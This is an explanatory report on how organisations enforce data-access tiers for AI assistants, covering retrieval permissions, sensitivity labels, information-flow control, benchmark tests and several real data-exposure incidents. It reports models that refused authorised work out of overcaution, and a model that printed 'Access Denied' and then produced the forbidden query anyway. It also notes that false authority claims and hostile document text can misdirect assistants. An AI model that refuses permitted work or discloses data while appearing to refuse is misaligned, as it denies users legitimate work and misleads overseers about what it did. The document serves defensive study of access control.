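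User tiers and data tiers can also conflict. A bank's security testers may hold some of its most sensitive information, such as a list of unfixed flaws in its systems, and the bank may not want its AI supplier to retain any of it. According to its *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic used to exclude customers with zero data retention from cyber verification. It now admits those with an exemption, but everyone else must accept retention. Security teams that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock cannot join the programme until customer-held storage is ready.

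## How is a tier enforced once an assistant can search internal files?

Organisations enforce a tier both at the edge of their network and inside it. Edge controls determine which AI tools staff can reach and what staff can send to them. Internal controls determine which files an assistant may read for each user and where its answers may go. Edge controls suit public AI tools, where the main worry is an employee pasting in a contract. They do little to stop a managed AI tool that can already open the contract from showing it to the wrong colleague.

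### Controls at the edge

Most edge controls run on a gateway, a system that staff web traffic passes through to reach the internet. Others run in the browser or on the device.

| Control | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site block | The address of a listed site | Tools missing from the list, and AI features inside permitted sites |
| Account restriction | Which organisation's account someone signs in with | Sensitive data sent from a permitted account |
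| Warning screen | A visit to the site | Whether the employee follows the advice |
| Upload block | An attached file | The same text, pasted or retyped |
| DLP | Known patterns and labels in a prompt or file | Reworded information, and traffic it cannot decrypt |

Many suppliers run personal and business accounts through the same website, so blocking the site blocks both. With an account restriction, the gateway sends the supplier a list of the organisations whose accounts are allowed, and the supplier rejects the rest. This works only if the supplier supports it. In Netskope's data to July 2026, 14% of AI users used both personal and organisation-managed AI apps.

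Data loss prevention (DLP) software can do more, but only if it can read the traffic. Encryption hides prompts from the gateway unless the employer has installed its own certificate on the device, which lets the gateway decrypt them. Even then, as *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes, software that looks for patterns misses reworded information. It will probably catch a card number but may miss "we're bidding just under nine million".

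Netskope, which sells gateways, advises customers to send all AI traffic through one and to match the data rules to each tool's approved uses. For example, a firm might let source code go to a coding assistant but block it from all other AI tools.

None of these controls works well on a device that the employer doesn't manage. If an employee uses her own phone on a mobile network, the traffic never reaches the gateway. On the office Wi-Fi, the gateway can still block a site but usually can't read the prompt, because the phone doesn't trust the employer's certificate. The employer can do more by protecting the file, either by blocking access to restricted documents from unmanaged devices or by showing them only in a browser that disables copying. The employee could still photograph her work screen and give the picture to a chatbot.

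### One question, step by step

Suppose a sales representative asks her firm's managed assistant what discount she may offer a customer. She may open the price list and some old emails in the firm's files, but not a confidential analysis of profit margins.

The system first has to establish who is asking. Once a user has signed in, the assistant can search with that user's permissions. Some assistants instead search from their own account, which can read everything, and then remove results the user isn't allowed to see. If that filter fails, or a developer leaves it out, the user may get a restricted file, such as a margin analysis. Searching with the user's permissions is safer, because later mistakes can't expose files that the search never reached.

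Next, the assistant looks for relevant passages. Many systems represent each passage as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and retrieve the passages closest to the question. The margin analysis may well be the closest match. Closeness measures only relevance, so the system has to check permission separately. The order matters too, because if the system picks the ten best matches and then removes eight that the user isn't allowed to see, the answer rests on two passages, even though the eleventh may have been both useful and permitted.

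The usual failure at this step is that somebody has shared a file too widely. Microsoft lets administrators limit Copilot's search to approved sites while they correct permissions, or hide a site from Copilot, but neither measure changes who can open the files. To remove access, an administrator can restrict the site to a named group, which also shuts out people with old sharing links.

The system then checks labels and usage rights. Some labels apply encryption that lets a person view a document but not copy from it, so Copilot offers a link instead of a summary. Administrators can also bar Copilot from using files that carry a particular label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule after Microsoft fixed a fault that had let Copilot use some labelled emails. The tester sent an email labelled Confidential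 about a fictitious project and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

A label rule can't protect material that has no label. In Microsoft Teams, a label on a whole team does not pass to the messages inside it, according to Microsoft. Copilot also doesn't recognise the labels that protect meetings and chats. If someone pasted the margin figures into a channel the representative belongs to, the rule would not stop Copilot from repeating them.

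The system now assembles the model's context, which contains the question, the passages that passed the checks and usually the earlier conversation. This is the last point at which the system can reliably withhold information, because permission rules do little to constrain a model once it has the text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes systems that check permissions again here and remove details the user may not see. *Permit* (2026) points out that filtered text can still leak information indirectly, because a model can combine what it receives. If one permitted email gives the price of an order as £100,000 and another gives the profit as £15,000, the assistant can work out the margin without opening the analysis.

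After the model writes its answer, DLP software can scan it for sensitive patterns, but the software cannot determine whether the answer came from a file that this user may not open, according to *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025). A figure of 15% looks the same whether it came from a public report or the confidential analysis.

The answer can also lose its source's label, because labels don't apply directly to prompts or responses, according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*. If the representative retypes the answer in a text message, no label goes with it. Copilot's chat does show the highest-priority label among the sources, and a new document that Copilot writes inherits that label. If Copilot can't apply the label, it leaves the text out of the document.

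Finally, the system logs the exchange. *AGL-1* sets a useful minimum for the retrieval record: the search query, the identity of the user or agent, the sources and their versions, and the reason for each decision to allow, deny or redact. Microsoft's audit log records which items Copilot accessed and their labels, but not the text of the prompt or the answer, which investigators have to find with a separate tool. The log also doesn't identify the device, and it has no record of Copilot's activity in Teams meetings without a transcript.

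### Everyone who will read the answer

These checks cover only the person who asked, which isn't enough if other people will read the answer. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue that an assistant should use a file only if everyone involved in the exchange may read it. If the representative asks it to draft a reply to a customer and copies in a colleague, the assistant should check all three people's permissions. If any of them lacks access to a file, the assistant should leave it out or, if the representative reviews the draft before sending it, ask for her explicit consent.

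Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a kind of label that suits this rule. The label on a file is the set of people who may read it, and an answer that draws on two files may go only to people in both sets:

readers(answer) = readers(file A) ∩ readers(file B)

If Ana, Ben and Cal may read file A, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read file B, only Ben and Cal may read an answer that draws on both. The group shrinks quickly as the assistant uses more files. If each of ten files is open to a random 90% of staff, only about 35% of staff may read an answer that draws on all ten.

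Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in Teams group channels, checks whether the person asking has the right to copy from a file, but not whether everyone else in the channel may open it. Microsoft warns the asker about this and lets administrators turn the agent off. The agent also does not apply information barriers, so a bank with rival deal teams would have good reason to turn it off.

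A model trained on an organisation's own files can answer from them without searching, so there may be no search results to filter. Bhatt and colleagues would let an employee use such a model only if she is allowed to read every document it was trained on. A model for the whole firm could then be trained only on files open to everyone there, while a payroll team's model could also use salary files. Microsoft sells a first version of this approach as Copilot Tuning.

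### No reading up, no writing down

A payroll officer asks an assistant to summarise the salary file and then, in the same session, draft a public email about job vacancies. She is allowed to do both, but salaries from the file could end up in the email.

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI assistants existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force was worried about the security of large computers that many people shared. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a general mathematical description of such a computer, with precise definitions of security and compromise. The Bell–LaPadula model that came out of this work has two main rules, which the textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* puts simply:

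- **No reading up:** a program may not read data above its level.
- **No writing down:** a program may not write data to a lower level.

In a common version, a program starts at a low level and rises to the level of the most sensitive file it has read. For an assistant, the two rules become:

level(file) ≤ clearance(user)

level(destination) ≥ highest level read in the session

The table applies them to the payroll officer, using the invented firm's levels from 1 (public) to 3 (restricted).

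| What the assistant has read | What it writes next | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Product brochure (1) | Public email (1) | Yes |
| Product brochure (1) | Note in the payroll file (3) | Yes |
| Salary file (3) | Note in the payroll file (3) | Yes |
| Salary file (3) | Public email (1) | No |

The public email breaks the second rule even if the draft never mentions pay. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, explained why. A program that can read a secret file and write to a less secret one might copy secrets into the less secret file. The system would still list that file at the lower level, so it could no longer control who saw the secrets. The system must therefore forbid this combination of access, whether or not the program would ever copy anything.

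This is stricter than the way employers treat people. The officer may write a public email an hour after reading the salary file, because her employer trusts her to leave the salaries out. Bell allowed a similar exemption for programs, but only after someone demonstrated that the program would not mix information in this way. That is hard to demonstrate for a language model, because its answer may draw on anything in its context. The practical options are to draft the email in a new session that does not include the salary file, or have a person check the draft and lower its label.

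The second option depends on how well the organisation controls who may change labels. The computer scientist John McLean illustrated this with an imaginary computer, System Z, on which a user could ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily. System Z satisfied both rules, yet users at the low level could read everything. Under Microsoft's guidance, users can replace the label that a Copilot draft inherits, and can remove it unless the organisation has made labels mandatory. An organisation that relies on these labels should at least review who lowers them.

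### Why everything ends up restricted

The ban on writing down leads to a simple rule for labelling whatever an assistant produces:

level(output) = max(levels of all inputs)

According to Microsoft, if Copilot drafts a proposal from a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief on competitors, the proposal becomes Highly Confidential. Using the highest label among the sources does not solve the aggregation problem that worries the military, since several individually harmless files can still produce a sensitive answer with a low label.

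More often, the rule sets labels too high. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line environment for agents in which an output takes the labels of every input that might have influenced it, even if some of those inputs did not. Designers accept this because nobody can reliably trace which inputs shaped a language model's output. For now, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), they can only assume that the output carries every input's label.

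Labels can therefore only rise. If an agent reads a restricted file at step 3 of a 20-step task, it has to treat steps 3 through 20 as restricted. If it keeps a memory, the next task starts out restricted too. Researchers call this label creep. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Staff then either can't send a routine email or get into the habit of approving every exception.

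In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much system design could limit the spread of sensitivity labels. They divided tasks among several agents, marked some steps as sensitive and measured the share of steps that involved sensitive data. Labels spread further when agents passed messages through intermediaries, because each intermediary picked up the label. With five working agents and four of 20 steps marked as sensitive, routing everything through a central hub raised the share by about five percentage points compared with an ideal layout. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread.

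Using more agents also helped, but it created more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal layout could not prevent label creep. The simulation used randomly generated tasks and no language model, so it gives little evidence of how bad the problem would be in a real office, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that systems also need a safe way to lower labels.

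One approach is to keep sensitive data away from the model that plans the work. In FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, the planning model can pass a sensitive result from one tool to another without reading it. If the plan depends on something in the result, a second model with no tools reads the data and replies in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With security rules in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Both models are now old.

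A fixed format limits what each reply reveals, but a user can learn more by combining replies. One yes-or-no answer might show that a salary is above £60,000, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one value out of 1,024. A system that releases such answers should therefore keep count of them.

### Roles and attributes

Labels record how sensitive a file is, but the organisation still has to decide who may open it. Role-based access control grants permissions by job. Attribute-based access control bases them on the user, the file, the action and circumstances such as the time or device.

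Roles are easy to understand and audit, since a manager can read the list of payroll officers and spot someone who has left. But roles multiply when permissions depend on several things at once. A firm with 20 jobs, five regions and three data levels could need 300 roles to cover every combination. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) calls this problem role explosion. An attribute-based system could replace many of these roles with one rule, such as requiring the user's region to match the file's. But somebody has to keep the attributes accurate, and one wrong region in the staff directory could open thousands of files to the wrong person.

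Attributes suit AI assistants better than roles because they can describe the tool as well as the user. A rule can let the payroll officer open the salary file through the secure assistant but not through the ordinary office assistant. A role that only permits her to read the file doesn't distinguish between the two. Most organisations already have roles, so a sensible approach is to keep them as an outer limit and use attributes to narrow access for each tool and task.

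Zisad's own test is weak evidence that attribute-based control works better than role-based control. On synthetic requests to a system for handling homework, attribute-based control made the right decision 58.5% of the time and role-based control 14.5%. Choosing at random between allow and deny would be right about half the time, so the 14.5% score suggests that the test's role-based system was a poor match for the task. Many of the rules depended on the state of the work, such as whether an assignment already had two reviews, and job titles don't capture that.

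### What connectors change

Connectors can link an assistant or agent to systems such as a customer database or a code repository, as well as to outside file stores. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools. Netskope reported in July 2026 that the number of people using MCP at its customers had grown by 250% in ten weeks. It counted only connections to servers on the internet, so it missed servers on an employee's computer or inside the company network. An edge gateway may also miss an agent reading an internal database, though it may detect the text when the agent sends it to a model in the cloud.

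Each connected system has its own permissions, and the connector needs credentials to access it. If an administrator sets up the connector with her own login, everyone who uses the assistant may see what she can see. It is safer for each user to authorise the connector separately.

Sensitivity labels often don't carry over when an assistant retrieves data. Copilot's chat doesn't recognise labels or encryption on data that arrives through plugins and connectors. Microsoft says this rarely matters because most such data is unlabelled, but names its own Power BI reports as an exception. Agents vary in how they handle labels. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork displays the highest label among its sources and applies it to new content. For agents that organisations build themselves, Microsoft warns that each development team will make its own decision about labels unless the organisation sets a requirement.

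Labeling the connection itself is simpler but crude. Flowsh gives each outside endpoint one label, whatever the agent fetches from it. If a document server holds both brochures and salary files, the cautious choice is to label everything from it restricted, which speeds up label creep.

Connectors also let agents write, so an agent can read a restricted file and post a summary in a public channel within one task, without human review. The system therefore has to apply the rule against writing information down to a lower level to every action, comparing what the agent has read with the level of the destination before anything leaves. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that remember earlier requests, includes such a check on the inputs to each tool and on each item to be displayed. If an item fails the display check, the system hides it and shows the rest. Hostile text in a document can misdirect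 a connected assistant, so these checks should run in separate software that the language model cannot override.

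## Can the language model itself keep the tiers?

A language model can't keep the tiers reliably enough to be the only safeguard. A firm could show its assistant every file, tell it who is asking, and instruct it to discuss salaries only with payroll officers. In most published tests, models given this kind of job disclosed a substantial share of what they should have withheld. One recent model made almost no mistakes when given exact rules, but ordinary software can apply exact rules too.

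A model can disclose information it should have withheld (a wrong disclosure) or refuse a request it should have answered (a wrong refusal). A useful test measures both, because a model that refuses every request makes no wrong disclosures.

### Training a model to recognise roles

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models for two invented companies with 20 roles each. Some were classifiers, which only decide whether to grant a request. These used either BERT-type models, which sort text into categories but don't write it, or general language models. In the other systems, a general language model wrote the answer or refusal.

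The researchers took half their data from Dolly, a public collection of requests. They grouped these requests by similarity and assigned them to roles. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the other half of the data. The table gives the results for the most accurate model of each type.

| Method | Wrong disclosures, Dolly | Wrong refusals, Dolly | Wrong disclosures, AI-written data | Wrong refusals, AI-written data |
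|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type classifier | 18.9% | 4.7% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Language-model classifier | 20.0% | 6.0% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Direct answer or refusal | 26.7% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 5.5% |

Wrong disclosures are measured as a share of the requests the system should have refused, and wrong refusals as a share of those it should have granted. Deciding on access separately from writing the answer worked better on both datasets.

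Nearly every system refused requests from people whose role didn't exist in the company. The systems were much less reliable when real employees asked for something outside their role, and even the best one refused only 82% of those requests. False claims of authority, such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this", also worked fairly often. One classifier handled 70% of such prompts correctly, and 87% after training on examples.

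These figures are rough. On the AI-written data, wrong disclosures varied greatly between training runs and company structures. A clustering program created the "permissions" in the Dolly data, so a model that failed on them could still do better with a real firm's rules. The language models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers didn't test what happens when a firm adds or changes a role after training, which firms often do.

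### From an error rate to 10,000 queries

Suppose staff send an assistant 10,000 queries, and 500 of them ask for something the person may not see. With the BERT-type classifier's error rates on Dolly:

wrong disclosures = 500 × 0.189 ≈ 95

wrong refusals = 9,500 × 0.047 ≈ 447

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when most requests are legitimate. The classifier would get about 94.6% of its decisions right, but an assistant that answered everybody would get 95% right while making 500 wrong disclosures.

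The 5% share of improper requests is an assumption, and none of these experiments measures it in a real workplace. If the share were 1%, the classifier would make about 19 wrong disclosures. The share could also grow once staff learned that roughly one improper request in five succeeds.

### Adding a second check

Database permissions make a cleaner test because they are exact. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) took two public sets of databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles with different rights to its tables and columns. Models had to turn an English question into a database query, or refuse if the user's role didn't allow that query.

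The researchers tried three approaches. In the first, a model read the rules in its prompt and decided in one step. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

| System | Databases | Forbidden requests that it allowed | Refusals that were wrong |
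|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step | Spider | 29.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two steps | Spider | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | Spider | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one step | BIRD | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two steps | BIRD | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | BIRD | 19.3% | 43.8% |

These percentages follow from the paper's reported precision and recall. The last column is a share of all refusals, not of all legitimate requests, so it can't be used directly in the 10,000-query calculation.

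The second check cut wrong disclosures by more than half on Spider and by more than three-quarters on BIRD. Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider but transferred poorly to BIRD, whose databases and rules are more complex. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's refusals on BIRD were mistakes. A firm that trained a model on last year's systems might see a similar drop in performance when it bought new ones.

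Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. A firm that counted refusals by searching for that phrase would wrongly count these responses as successful refusals.

GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B are both more than two years old, so newer models would probably do better. A more basic limitation of the test is that it used a conventional program to work out which requests each role allowed, and that program could have enforced the rules itself without errors of this kind.

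### Changing the model's internals

*Permit* adjusts the model while it writes and leaves the prompt unchanged. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found that stating a user's permissions shifts these numbers in consistent directions. In one model, 13 directions out of 3,584 dimensions captured 80% of the variation. Permit learns a small correction for each permission level and applies it along such directions, without retraining the model.

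The test used about 16,000 documents from a medical dataset, with four roles and four permission levels for each. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024.

| Method | Answers that leaked restricted information, Llama | The same, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Permit, stronger version | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The Permit paper doesn't report a rate of wrong refusals. The closest measure is recall, the share of permitted facts that reached the answer. Llama's recall with Permit was 81%, almost the same as with no rules, so Permit apparently didn't prevent leaks by making the model say less. When users tried tricks such as pretending to be an administrator, Llama leaked in 1.0% of cases with Permit and 14.0% with rules in the prompt. The paper offers no formal guarantee and presents Permit as an addition to existing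 access controls.

A model can also hold restricted information because somebody trained it on internal files. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, keep such knowledge apart by training a separate adapter for each group of files with the same access rules. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original model. When a user asks a question, the surrounding system checks their credentials and switches on only the adapters they may use, so the model never has to decide whether to refuse.

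The tests therefore measure separation and give no refusal rate. They used Llama 3.1 8B and an older Mistral model, with public datasets such as exam questions and news stories standing in for company files. On four of the five datasets, an auditor could tell which adapter was active with a score of at least 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the switch works, but it doesn't show how often a user could still get a forbidden fact.

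The method is harder to apply to people who need several domains. *Permissioned LLMs* reports that answers got worse when the system combined adapters, and that training a new adapter for each combination of domains worked best. Ten domains allow up to 1,023 combinations, though the researchers expect real organisations to need far fewer. The method also restricts only what a model learned in training, so the firm still has to control which files reach the model's context.

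### Do newer models do better?

Some models can keep the tiers, at least when the rules are complete and explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as guardrails, which review a request before the system carries it out. The harder part of the test had 1,215 requests from public examples of two access-control programs, which also supplied the correct answers. Each model saw the rules, the request and the relevant facts.

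Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly refused ten of 767 legitimate ones. At those rates, the 10,000-query example would produce about one wrong disclosure and 124 wrong refusals. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the forbidden requests, or 58%, and failed to approve 111 of the legitimate ones. The 27B model's result is impressive, but the examples were public and may have been in its training data.

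The study also shows how a low disclosure rate can mislead. In another part of the test, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed structured review, and it gave no usable decision on at least 117 of 160 requests. The system blocked all of these requests, so the model's unusable output made it look safe.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) set a messier task for ten leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models acted as agents in an invented consulting firm. Each of the 135 test cases came in two versions that differed only in who was asking, who had written a document or what the session allowed. In one case, a memo contains a request to email a client's contact list. The agent should comply if the memo's author is a verified colleague and refuse if the author is an unverified outsider.

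Without this information, the models carried out 60% of unauthorised requests. With it, they carried out about 14%, but also failed to complete 37% of authorised ones. At those rates, the 10,000 queries would produce about 70 unauthorised actions and 3,500 failures on authorised requests. Ordinary office work would probably go better, because the researchers chose requests close to the boundary and some failures came from the test's five-turn limit.

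GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33–61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 erred the other way, completing 79% of authorised requests but refusing only 32% of unauthorised ones. When models refused authorised requests, a common reason was that the material seemed sensitive ("this is HR data"). These tests date from April and May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

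Siu and colleagues also calculated that if outside software blocked every unauthorised action, the share of cases in which a model handled both versions correctly would rise from 49% to only 63%, because blocking can't make an overcautious agent send a file it is allowed to send.

### Why a refusal is different from a filter

If permission-filtered retrieval keeps the salary file out of the model's context, no wording of the question can get the model to quote it. If the file is in the context and the model is supposed to refuse, every new wording is another chance for the user. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

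1 − (1 − p)^k

At the 1% leakage rate that Permit allowed under attack, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, because a model may refuse the same trick every time, or higher, because a persistent user may learn from each refusal.

Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that "access control is absolute" and that probabilistic solutions are not good enough. That is a little too strict as a description of practice, since filters also fail when somebody sets the permissions wrongly. But an administrator can look up who may open the salary file, correct the list and know that the correction will hold, whereas nobody can list all the sentences that would get a model to reveal the file's contents.

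### Where a model's judgement helps

The strongest argument for having the model control disclosure is that some sensitive information isn't covered by any rule. Suppose a sales representative asks an assistant to answer a customer, and the email thread includes the lowest price her firm would accept. She is allowed to read the thread, and it has no sensitivity label, so a filter based on her permissions lets everything through. To keep the price out of the reply, a person or the model has to recognize that the customer shouldn't see it.

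*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 125 invented office tasks. In each task, the model could find four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. Nothing was labelled, so the model had to judge which was which from the content and the relationship between the people.

| Model | Tasks with at least one wrong disclosure | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items left out |
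|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-5 made a wrong disclosure in more than a quarter of the tasks, which is too often for a firm to let it send such messages unchecked. Still, it withheld almost 89% of the sensitive items, none of which a filter based on the sender's permissions would have caught. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed less, but the main tradeoff was that it left out nearly half of what the recipient needed.

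All three models date from 2025. The data are largely AI-generated, and GPT-5.2 both wrote the items and judged whether each answer disclosed them. Human reviewers agreed with the labels 82.5% to 95% of the time, so some apparent errors may be cases where reasonable colleagues would disagree.

A sensible arrangement lets the model withhold more than the filter does, but never release what the filter has withheld. The model's mistakes can then cause extra refusals but no extra disclosures. The extra refusals can be numerous, though. When Jing and colleagues added a second reviewing model after Qwen3.5-27B and required both to agree, the pair eliminated the one wrong approval but refused 171 legitimate requests that Qwen had allowed.

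## What do documented failures show?

A tier can fail even when the organisation has a relevant rule. In the six cases below, from 2024 to 2026, the usual problem was an exception with unclear limits, a worker who broke the rule, software that failed to apply it, or access that was wider than necessary. Where staff or their tools exposed data, nobody has publicly shown that an outsider misused it, but the organisations were often poorly equipped to detect misuse.

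### An exception for the head of a cybersecurity agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps defend US government networks. In 2025 DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff. They could use DHSChat instead, which keeps what users type inside federal networks. CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, asked for permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May and got it.

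DHS officials told Politico that the acting US cyber chief uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). None of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", which restricts the release of sensitive information.

The officials said security sensors flagged the uploads in August, with several alerts in the first week, and that senior staff then reviewed the possible damage. The incident became public on 27 January 2026. CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was short-term and limited. It said he last used the tool in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had.

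These accounts conflict. CISA's date for his last use is at least two weeks before the sensors raised the alarm, but according to the officials, he was still uploading files after that date. CISA's reply also doesn't address whether he was allowed to upload these documents. Permission to use a tool does not remove the limit on how sensitive the data entered into it can be, and CISA did not say what limit the exception set. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the uploads broke a rule.

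No specific harm has come to light, and the outcome of the review is not public. DHS policy calls for investigating such exposures and deciding on discipline, which can range from retraining to loss of a security clearance. Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, asked CISA on 5 February for the review's findings, the uploaded files and any guidance on the exception's scope. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. He set a deadline of 19 February, but no reply appears to be public.

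Later that month DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) describes growing concern, about much more than ChatGPT, over whether he was qualified to lead the agency, while a senior DHS official praised his "remarkable job". So the move is poor evidence of what the review found. In January, CISA said it still blocked ChatGPT unless it had approved an exception.

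An exception like this one should name the data as well as the person and the tool, and it should expire automatically. Wording such as "ChatGPT, published documents only, until 31 July" would have settled most of the dispute. It helped that the sensors still monitored a user who was both exempt from the block and in charge of the agency, but by the officials' account, they flagged the uploads without stopping them.

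### A spreadsheet of flood victims

After floods in 2022, the Australian state of New South Wales offered to buy back, rebuild or raise flood-prone homes in its Northern Rivers region. The NSW Reconstruction Authority, which collected the applicants' details, had not authorised staff to use ChatGPT. Butcher (2026) reports in *New details emerge on RA data breach* that Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, told a parliamentary hearing that a contractor had broken the state government's IT policies.

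Between 12 and 15 March 2025, this temporary worker uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' information, downloaded from one of the programme's Salesforce systems, to a personal ChatGPT account. The authority's IT monitoring detected the file, but the authority took months to establish what it contained. The worker first supplied the wrong files, and because the account was personal, the authority brought in forensic specialists to examine the upload.

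The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, said she received formal notice on 7 July. The authority told the public on 6 October, almost seven months after the upload. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* noted that 6 October was a public holiday in the state. Saffin later told the hearing that the delay "wasn't satisfactory".

The authority and its officials have given several figures for the size of the breach, which count different things.

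| Figure | What it counts | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12,000 | Rows in the spreadsheet | October 2025 |
| Up to 3,000 | People who might be affected, while analysts were still checking | 6 October 2025 |
| 2,031 | People whose information the analysts confirmed was in the file | Mid-October 2025 |
| More than 10,000 | "Individual records", in Clarke's description of the file | February 2026 |

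The early figure, from NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, was an upper limit published when the authority expected the analysis to take a few more days. Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025) reported the confirmed count of 2,031 on 14 October, which is consistent with that limit. There are about six rows for each affected person. The authority hasn't explained the ratio, but one applicant may well have had several entries, and some rows may have contained no personal information.

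According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the file included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no passport, driver's licence, Medicare or tax file numbers. The authority has found no evidence that a third party obtained the data, and it considers the risk of misuse low. This is only moderately reassuring, because the state cybersecurity agency's monitoring of the internet and the dark web could reveal a published copy of the file but not one kept private. In a register entry dated 26 March 2026, the authority still described the period of exposure as "Ongoing". It has not said in its notices whether it asked OpenAI to delete the file.

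The authority has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools, expanded staff training and added guidance on AI to its privacy plan. An independent review recommended stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks on data security. The authority also limited manual downloads from its core systems, which may be the most useful change. Without the export, the worker could still have pasted one applicant's details into ChatGPT, but probably not those of 2,031 people. A limit on downloads also protects against leaks that don't involve AI, such as a spreadsheet sent to a private email address.

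Clarke established that the upload broke policy, but it is less clear that the worker knowingly ignored the rule. The authority issued "clear guidance" on unapproved AI tools only after the upload, so the worker may not have known about the policy or understood it.

### A label rule that stopped working

In January 2026, some Microsoft 365 customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled Confidential, although they had set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop it. Microsoft traced the problem to a code fault that let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

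Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft described the cause in an advisory on 3 February. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, and Microsoft expected to finish the repair by 24 February. The fault may have begun well before the first report. A writer for Office365ITPros, a blog by specialists in Microsoft's office software, could not tell whether it had always existed or had arrived with an update. The blog's organisation was affected, and the writer didn't notice until a reader mentioned the problem in a comment.

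Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The user had written the emails involved. This is an important limit on the harm, since on Microsoft's account a sales representative could not have used the fault to read the finance director's drafts.

The user's right to read an email is only one condition of the permission test. The label rule also limits how sensitive an email the tool may handle, and Copilot handled emails above that limit. A law firm might have such a rule because a client has refused to let AI process its documents and the firm has agreed. The lawyer who wrote to the client may read her own letter, but the firm would still break that agreement if Copilot summarised it.

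Sent messages can also contain more than the sender wrote. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read entire threads in these folders, including the messages that users were replying to. Someone who asks for a summary of a long thread may have forgotten a confidential figure near the bottom, and could disclose it by copying the summary into a message to a customer.

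Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact". That may be true of the customers' settings, but an administrator who checked them would have seen a rule that looked as if it was working. Microsoft conceded in the same statement that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

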